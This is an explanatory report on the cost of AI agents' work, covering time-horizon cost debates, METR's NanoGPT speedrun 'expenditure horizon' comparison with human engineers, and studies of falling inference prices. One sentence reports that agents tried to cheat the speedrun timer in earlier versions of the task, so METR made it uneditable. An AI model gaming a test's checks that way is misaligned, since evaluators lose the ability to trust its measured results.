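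The spending limit has to cover unusually expensive runs and the longest tasks the model ever solves, whereas the horizon is the length of task it solves half the time. Ord's figures imply that GPT-5's measured horizon reaches two hours at a limit of $240. That limit is not the usual cost of a two-hour task and could be many times higher.

Cutting off a long run is also a poor substitute for a smaller budget if the agent waits for a reminder to submit its work. METR's scaffold sends this reminder when the tokens are nearly used up, which produces the late jump in the curve for some models. An agent with a much smaller budget would get the reminder much sooner and might submit an acceptable answer then. Greenblatt gives GPT-5 as an example of a model whose results at low cost suffer in this way. Ord agreed that METR's curves don't show the best that each model could do for the money.

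### What the cost of successful runs leaves out

The cost of successful runs is also a poor measure, because users pay for failures as well. If a successful run costs s, a failed run costs f, and the probability of success is p, the average cost per success is

s + f · (1 − p)/p

At the 50% horizon, the cost per success is s + f, the cost of a successful run plus that of a failed one. In the example, a failed two-hour task might cost $2, the same as a successful one, making the cost per success $4, or $2 an hour. If failed runs instead continue until they reach the $8 limit, the cost per success is $10, or $5 an hour, which is more than the $4 an hour that Ord's method gives. A user who knew roughly how long the task was could avoid most of this extra cost by setting a lower limit.

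The best-known evidence for low cost ratios leaves out failed runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, reports that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. The paper prices human work at $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer. At a model's horizon, where half of its runs fail, a ratio of 10% for successful runs becomes 20% if failures cost the same as successes, and 60% if they cost five times as much. The 80% figure is also weak evidence about tasks at the horizon, because successes are most common on short tasks, and 66 of the study's 170 tasks take a person less than a minute. The models date from early 2025 or before.

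*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found similar ratios in a wider range of occupations. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4% and 10% as much, again before any adjustment for failures. The paper adds that a person may still have to check the results. At $120 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $20, twice the cost that Ord's figures imply for GPT-5 on a 45-minute task.

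The cost ratio also depends on which person the agent replaces. METR times skilled people who are new to the project. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, contractors who were new to it took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent that costs 10% as much as a contractor would therefore cost 50% to 180% as much as a maintainer on the same wage. This affects Ord's hourly rates as much as Greenblatt's ratios, but it wouldn't change the trend if the ratio between the two groups' times stayed the same for longer tasks.

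The scaffold affects the results too. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's scaffold used more tokens per action because OpenAI's interface didn't allow it to request several alternative replies at once. METR warns that this can make comparisons of token use between models misleading. It raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A plot of the budgets over time would therefore show a rise that came partly from the interface.

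### Which data would decide it

Ord has shown that the last part of a model's headline horizon can be very expensive, so a forecast based on METR's trend may be too early for anyone who has to limit costs. He hasn't shown that hourly costs rise from one generation of models to the next. Greenblatt has shown that growing bills don't by themselves make agents less competitive, but offers no data on whether the cost ratio has been stable.

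A direct test would compare how fast the cost of a task at the horizon grows with how fast the horizon itself grows. If the cost doubles every three months and the horizon doubles every four, the ratio of agent cost to human cost doubles once a year. An agent that starts at 10% of human cost then takes about 40 months to become as expensive as a person, while its horizon grows a thousandfold. An agent that starts at 50% takes one year. The present level of the cost ratio therefore matters as much as its trend, and the two methods of measurement disagree most about the level.

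To measure both, researchers would need the cost of every run, including failures, at the prices customers paid when each model came out. They could then calculate the cost per success for tasks close to each model's horizon and plot it against release date. METR publishes the raw data behind its horizons, and Ord thought METR could do this analysis fairly easily.

To measure each model's affordable horizon, researchers would have to run agents separately at several budgets, with a scaffold suited to each, and tell the agents how much they could spend. Greenblatt suggested that METR might do this at some point. If the affordable horizon at a ratio of 5% doubles about as fast as the headline horizon, models are mainly becoming able to do larger tasks. If it grows much more slowly, much of the headline trend comes from higher spending.

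The newest models are the hardest to include. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Measuring longer horizons would require timing people on longer tasks, and at $120 an hour, one 40-hour attempt would cost $4,800 in wages.

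## The NanoGPT speedrun: agents and human engineers on one dollar axis

In July 2026, METR used dollars to compare agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every entry runs on eight H100 processors, and the clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28 on a set sample. Contestants may change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

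The contest suits a cost comparison for several reasons. An entry is scored by the percentage of time it saves, so even a small improvement raises the score, whereas a time horizon is based only on whether an agent passes or fails. Checking an entry costs little because training takes less than two minutes, although the timings are noisy and have to be averaged over many repeats. The public history also shows what people achieved from any starting point. Some of the work is useful outside the contest too. Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from an early record, and METR notes that developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

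METR calls its measure the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person with the same money make equal progress. Below it the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. If A(x) is the agent's speedup after x dollars and a person needs c dollars for each 1%, the expenditure horizon is the x at which

A(x) = x/c

To find it, METR needed the human price c and a capability curve for each agent.

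### The price of 1% in human work

METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants. They recalled spending 142 hours on six of their records, which together gave a speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's average was 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the contestants' own figures added up to 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied all the estimates by that factor. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

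The scaling factor has a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. Even the upper figure may be too low. One contestant spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records. That is more than the 24 hours the two contestants reported for an average record. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contestants used.

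The price also depends on the stage of the contest. Before record 19, when people were mostly bringing in known techniques, a 1% speedup cost only about $200. METR uses the price from the later records, where the effort per 1% speedup stayed surprisingly steady as the training time halved.

### What the agents found for $10,000

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and takes 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and processor time combined. The scaffold prompted agents to continue when they tried to finish early. It also kept the timer in a file they couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

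Timing noise inflated the raw results. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the code, enough that some would look fast by luck. METR therefore reran each reportedly faster solution at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%.

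These gains are small, but the task is hard. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, reports that the leading models of the time struggled even to reproduce known records from detailed hints. Still, at METR's price for human work, a person could match Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain for only about $3,750. METR estimates all the human work on the contest at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on its progress.

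The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the processors, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took. He rejected others as brittle, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost at 3.28. The acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The human price is based on accepted records, so it is fairer to credit the agents with only these changes. They amount to speedups of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 from a person.

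METR also recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human price. In the table, the speedup at each horizon is the horizon divided by the price.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

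METR argues that an error in the human price changes the horizon much more than it changes the speedup at the horizon. That holds in the lower two rows, where the horizon grows about fourfold and the speedup hardly changes, because the agents had almost stopped improving. It doesn't hold in the top row. If people can find a 1% speedup for $1,000, both agents fall behind them almost at once, and GPT-5.5 comes out ahead of Opus 4.8. The $14,400 figure is also beyond the $10,000 limit, so it is apparently valid only if Opus 4.8 would have found almost nothing more.

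A single run per model is weak evidence for any of these numbers. METR's error bands cover the noise in the timings, but not how much the result might vary if the same agent ran again.

### Why running a good agent twice doesn't double the gain

If an agent beats a person at $1,000, it seems that a user could run it again from where it stopped and gain as much again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this usually fails. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them. An agent can reach only the share λ nearest the ground, but it picks those faster for the money. After a user has spent x_A on the agent and x_H on people, the share of apples left is

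λ · e^(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here r_A and r_H are the rates, per dollar spent, at which agents and people find unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose there are 100 apples and the agent can reach 30 of them. Let r_A be 1 and r_H be 0.1 per thousand dollars. The table shows how many apples each would pick working alone.

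| Spent | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 19 | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Person | 10 | 18 | 26 | 33 |

The agent picks 19 apples with its first $1,000 and 7 with its second, because most of the low ones are gone by then. The person picks nearly as many with the second $1,000 as with the first. Their totals are equal at about $3,400, which is the expenditure horizon.

A user who can also hire people should switch much earlier, at about $1,350, when the next dollar buys more apples from a person than from the agent. The expenditure horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on an agent. By the switching point, the agent has picked 22 apples that would have cost about $2,510 in human work, a saving of about $1,160.

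The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before. Earlier human work doesn't change the comparison, because people make improvements both within and beyond agents' reach, but earlier work by agents uses up improvements that the next agent could have found. At least one record before number 78 came from an AI system, so METR's horizons are probably shorter than they would be on code that only people had improved.

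The same kind of crossing appeared earlier in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024 that scored agents and people on a continuous scale. Agents did better on small budgets and people on large ones. PaperBench showed the same pattern a year later. METR's speedrun results fit the model fairly well, but the newer agents' scores levelled off less sharply than the formula implies. They kept rising roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars.

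### Experiments cost more than tokens

RE-Bench's cost curves left out the computing power that agents used for experiments. Doing the same on the speedrun would have excluded around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments made up 80% of the $3,300 that Opus 4.8 had spent at its horizon, the tokens cost $660.

Human engineers spent far less on experiments than the agents did. The contestant with 18 records spent about $3,000 of his own money on computing, or $170 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 of labour per record at METR's wage. He and the other interviewee often tested ideas on a single processor, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR leaves computing costs out of the human price, but including them would raise it by only about 5%.

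METR admits that its scaffold was probably inefficient, since the agents had constant access to 32 processors and ran many experiments. It argues that a better scaffold would barely change the horizon, and this holds if human work costs $2,500 per 1% improvement. A person would then reach 1.5% for $3,750, so an agent that stops improving at 1.5% can't have a horizon above that, even if it works for free. But if human work is cheaper than METR thinks, a better scaffold could lengthen the horizon considerably. At $1,000 per 1%, the ceiling is $1,500, while the measured horizon is only $120.

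### What the measure can miss

An agent trained on later records can copy them instead of finding its own improvements. METR first tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs as evidence. The models showed no knowledge of records after number 78 when METR asked about them, so the gains in the main test are probably real discoveries. The models' developers haven't said whether they train on the speedrun. If they do, the results overstate how well the agents would do on a new problem.

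The comparison also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher who uses coding agents was using more than $600 of tokens a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, so agents would account for about a third of the combined cost.

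METR's own investigation of Anthropic, published in November, suggests that these teams matter more at present than agents working alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely to researchers using models as assistants. This effect can be large even when the expenditure horizon is short. METR would like to measure a curve for teams by comparing researchers with and without AI help, but the experiment is hard to organise. Its result is also uncertain, since some earlier studies found that people did worse with AI than without it.

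If agents keep improving, the expenditure horizon will eventually become undefined, because the curves never cross once an agent does better than a person at every budget. Shortly before that point, the curves would run almost parallel, so a small error in either could move the crossing by thousands of dollars. METR suggests that evaluators could then describe agents by the price of each further 1%, as it now describes people.

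### Later models on a different track

METR's test predates several stronger models. It didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested all three on another track of the speedrun, where contestants may change little besides the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters) and its settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, so lower is better.

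Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. The baseline is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap to human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
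| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The best results partly reflect how long each run lasted, but the newer models were also ahead after 24 hours. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next week or so, so it slowed down a lot but hadn't plateaued. These results suggest that the newest models would have longer expenditure horizons than Opus 4.8. We can't tell how much longer, because nobody has estimated what it costs a person to remove a step, and agents that run for the same time can spend very different amounts.

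An earlier experiment shows how much agents on this track can depend on human help. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 processors. At an assumed $3 an hour, the processor time cost $42,000, not including tokens. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps when the human baseline was 2,990. But staff intervened about 100 times, and both agents could read the methods that human contestants were publishing. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

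Cunningham and Shetty's formula leaves out this kind of borrowing, though they acknowledge that each human discovery can put further improvements within agents' reach. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem that people are still working on could therefore grow again even if its underlying model stays the same.

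## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any available system reaches a given score. Researchers broadly agree that it has been falling, but their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year (a tenfold fall means the price drops to a tenth). Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers track the price per token of a model that reaches the score, while others track the cost of completing the whole task.

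In this invented example, two new models come out at a tenth of an old model's price per token.

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $10 | 1 million | 50% | $10 |
| New small model | $1 | 10 million | 50% | $10 |
| New strong model, small budget | $1 | 1 million | 50% | $1 |
| New strong model, large budget | $1 | 10 million | 70% | $10 |

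If only the small model comes out, the price per token of a model with a 50% success rate falls tenfold, but the task still costs $10 because the small model uses ten times as many tokens. The strong model cuts the cost of the task to $1 at the same success rate. But a user who always wants the best available result still pays $10 and may not notice the drop.

A task can also become cheaper while the price per token rises. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, although the number of tokens fell nearly ninefold.

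### Price per token at equal scores

The best-known figures on token prices come from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI. They took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched or beat each score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

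GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku matched that score a year later for $0.50, and Phi 4 beat it in December 2024 for $0.12. The trend line that Cottier and colleagues fit to these prices falls 40-fold a year, whereas the first and last prices alone imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. A score of 33% is only 8 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

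The fastest rates come from very short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same test fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, in data covering four models over seven months. Extrapolating the fitted line to a full year gives a fall of almost 900-fold. Cottier and colleagues doubt that the fastest falls will persist, because they are also the most recent.

### The cost of doing the task

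Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model had used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time in years, and logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a given score, so a value of −1.67 means the cost falls 5.3-fold each year. The main fit leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

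The price of a fixed level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a price rise of nearly 50% to a 32-fold fall. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents, so the estimate most relevant to agents' capability curves is the least certain.

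Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Record scores took so much more inference that costs rose even though tokens got cheaper. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about half of the progress to higher spending, because scores among models on the cost frontier rose about half as fast once the regression held cost fixed. Controlling for cost made no difference when they ran the same check on the record-setting models alone, but there were only seven of those, too few to say much either way.

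The most recent estimate comes from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI published in September 2026. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they too counted the tokens each model used on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, from 2023 onwards. It fell faster in mathematics (50% to 52% a quarter) than in games (39% to 43%).

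The average rate combines a fast early decline with a slower later one. The cost of reaching a given score was falling by 66% a quarter when a model first reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Three of the five benchmarks showed this slowdown. It may help explain why Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band of GPQA scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman's report gives the example of a score of about 81% on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question. That 725-fold fall probably won't continue at the same pace.

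### The whole market instead of the cheapest model

Prices fall much more slowly when the index covers every model on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a single capability scale estimated from 64 benchmarks. Government statisticians often measure inflation by following the same product from month to month. By that method, the price of AI tokens fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies rarely reprice a model after launch. Instead, they release new models that cost about as much as the ones they replace and can do more.

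Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates how price varies with quality and then asks how the price of a given quality changes over time. For a model e in month t, the regression is

log(price) = α + β · θₑ + δₜ + error

where θₑ is the model's estimated capability and δₜ is the price level in that month after allowing for capability. On Zhu's main version, the price per token fell about 40% a year, which is 1.7-fold, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all.

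Zhu's 1.7-fold figure differs from Epoch AI's partly because Zhu averages over models, while Epoch AI looks only for the cheapest. That can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price still fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the threshold. Zhu also studies a later period and measures capability on a scale built from 64 benchmarks, so a company can't reach a high level by doing well on just one of them. The result depends heavily on the choice and weighting of models. In a subset of 56 models in 2025, the hedonic price fell about 7-fold, and over 20-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models that customers used most.

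Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data don't show whether it rose or fell. An index starting in April 2025 rises by 36% a year, one starting in September 2025 more than doubles each year, and one starting in March 2026 falls by 38% a year. All three uncertainty intervals include no change, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so it neither supports nor contradicts their 13-fold figure.

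| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | Up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5- to 12-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question at a given score | From 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | A token from a typical model of given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

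The two middle rows are the most relevant to someone who wants to know when an agent's work will become affordable, because they account for token use. They still describe a buyer who always picks the cheapest model for the job.

### Prices in late 2026

List prices for flagship models look similar to those of two years earlier. Using Zhu's mix of three input tokens for every output token, GPT-6 Astra costs $20 per million tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8, while GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024. Models can now do more for that price. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs like its larger Fable 5.1 on much of its work. Opus 5.5 also costs less than Opus 5 did.

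Xataka also reports that subscribers commonly feel their credits run out faster with each new model. This is compatible with a steep fall in the price of a fixed level of performance, because subscribers mostly move to the newest model and give it harder work, like the user in the first example who keeps paying $10.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in price to hardware, algorithms and competition. They use an earlier estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing drops 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. To estimate the effect of competition, they compare the prices of open-weight models with those of all models. Sellers have little room to mark up open-weight models because any company can host them. If the price of open-weight models falls more slowly than the price of all models, they attribute the difference to shrinking markups. They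 attribute the rest of the fall to algorithms.

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The three factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding. The figure of about 3 for algorithms is a residual, so it includes everything that is neither hardware nor markup. The two estimates of it are similar, but their intervals run from about 1.4 to 7.9, so it is still uncertain. Without the restriction to the best-value models, the figure for open models on GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85, which would mean no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers have goals other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed.

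"Algorithms" covers several improvements. Better training lets a small model match an older large one, often through distillation, in which the small model is trained to imitate a strong model's reasoning. Engineers have found ways to produce each token with less computation or memory. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, and Epoch AI cites Claude Sonnet 4 as much less wordy than Sonnet 3.7.

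The hardware share may be too low for agents, because their long histories strain a chip's memory more than its arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. These figures measure capacity, not price, but they suggest that some of what looks like algorithmic progress could come from chips that better balance memory and arithmetic.

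Competition plainly affected prices in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze theirs within six weeks, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until rivals catch up. The loss of that markup would explain why the price falls steeply at first, and this part of the fall could then happen only once for a given capability.

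### What list prices leave out

A company may set its list price well below its own cost to win customers, or well above it to recover what it spent on training. Large customers also negotiate unpublished discounts. The prices buyers pay have fallen faster than Zhu's index if those discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk, but Zhu has no way to tell which has happened.

Caching makes price declines especially hard to measure for agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs on Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort. Cached input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Halving the output price would therefore cut the bill by 27%, while halving the cached input price would cut it by 13%. A price index that assumes three input tokens per output token and no caching is based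 on a very different mix of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues included cached tokens for SWE-bench Verified, but used current cache prices throughout because no historical ones were available.

The measured fall in price counts only the cheapest provider, so everyone could benefit from it in theory, but rather few can in practice. The cheapest host may be slow, and a company that switches models has to test its product again. Gundlach and colleagues also dropped cases where a model's price rose because a cheap host had stopped offering it. That is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but customers who depended on the model still faced a higher price.

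Benchmark questions that leak into training data can distort the estimated fall in price even when they barely change the ranking of models. Zhu found signs of possible leakage in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but the yearly fall shrank from 59% to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. The index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models as well as their order, because it values each gain in capability by how much more the better models cost. Without the six benchmarks, that price difference per unit of capability halved. The main version, which allows for error in the capability estimates, showed a smaller change that could be due to chance.

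### Do inference costs persist?

The rates above are central to a disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI. Ord considers inference a lasting burden because users pay for it on every task. He thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so its benefits come with a higher cost per task. He also thinks the training itself gives poor returns. He noted from OpenAI's launch charts for o1 that 100 times more inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take roughly 10,000 times more computing power for training.

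In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that spending more on inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, that newly possible tasks tend to need long outputs, and that the initial cost can be high. It disputes that the cost stays high, roughly estimating that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A job that only a $50,000 run can do today would cost $500 in two years at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower one.

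It also questions the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have only a few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better training methods can make the slope much steeper. Ord accepts that researchers have made models far more efficient and that reinforcement learning improves them somewhat even when answer length is fixed, but he doesn't think this improvement is large enough to drive progress.

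Epoch AI acknowledges that models below some size may be too small to work well as agents, however well developers train them. It also notes that distilled models seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to real work. It considers its own survey of token prices poor evidence here because the survey leaves out the long outputs of reasoning models and is unusually exposed to leaked test questions. Emberson and Roodman's later report corrects the first of these two problems, and its 13-fold rate is a little faster than the reply assumed. But its five benchmarks contain only puzzles and exam-style problems. Nobody has yet shown a comparable fall for long agent tasks, and the one relevant estimate, from SWE-bench Verified, is too imprecise to show one.

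Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the cost of an old capability can fall while the cost of the newest one rises, as Gundlach and colleagues found. A company that wants the same invoices processed every year can expect its bill to shrink, but a laboratory that always needs the strongest agent pays the initial price of each new level of performance. That price can't rise indefinitely, because many buyers would eventually settle for the previous year's performance. If a record-setting run costs $10 at first and the cost rises 3-fold a year, it reaches $270 after three years. At 18-fold a year, it reaches about $58,000, and many buyers would have settled long before then.

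## How long a cost barrier lasts: the case of ARC-AGI

If the price of a capability falls at a steady rate, the length of a cost barrier follows from simple arithmetic. Let C be what the capability costs today, B the most a user can pay, and f the factor by which the price falls each year. After t years, the price is C/f^t. It reaches B when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

The table gives the wait in years.

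| Yearly fall in price (f) | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, so an error in the starting price changes it little. If the capability costs twice as much as the user thought, the wait grows by about five months at f = 5 and by less than four at f = 10. An error in f matters more. For a hundredfold gap, the wait is ten months longer if the price falls 5-fold a year than if it falls 10-fold. A growing budget also shortens the wait. If the user can pay twice as much each year while the price falls 5-fold, the gap shrinks 10-fold a year.

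The price may not fall at a steady rate. If it follows the pattern that Emberson and Roodman found, the yearly decline slows evenly from about 75-fold when a score is new to about 5-fold two years later. A hundredfold gap would then close in about 1.4 years for someone who starts waiting when the score is new. Someone who starts two years later, and faces a 5-fold yearly decline from then on, would wait 2.9 years.

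### From $4,560 to 52 cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find this easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

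The benchmark is suitable for testing the formula because ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, has treated cost as a required part of a result since December 2024. That month it tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle for the same work.

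A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. ARC Prize's announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, put the efficiency gain at about 390-fold. GPT-5.2 Pro may not have been the first cheaper system to match o3. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 87.5% in November. Its cost was unknown but was "presumably" $44.26. Early in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

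The next table compares these price falls with the waits the formula gives. The first row uses o3's cheaper setting and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75% at 49 cents in November 2025. All waits are in years.

| Score to match | Price fall | Wait at f = 5 | Wait at f = 10 | Wait at f = 50 | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | $26 → $0.49 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 87.5% | $4,560 → $44.26 (presumed) | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
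| 87.5% | $4,560 → $11.64 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 87.5% | $4,560 → $0.52 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

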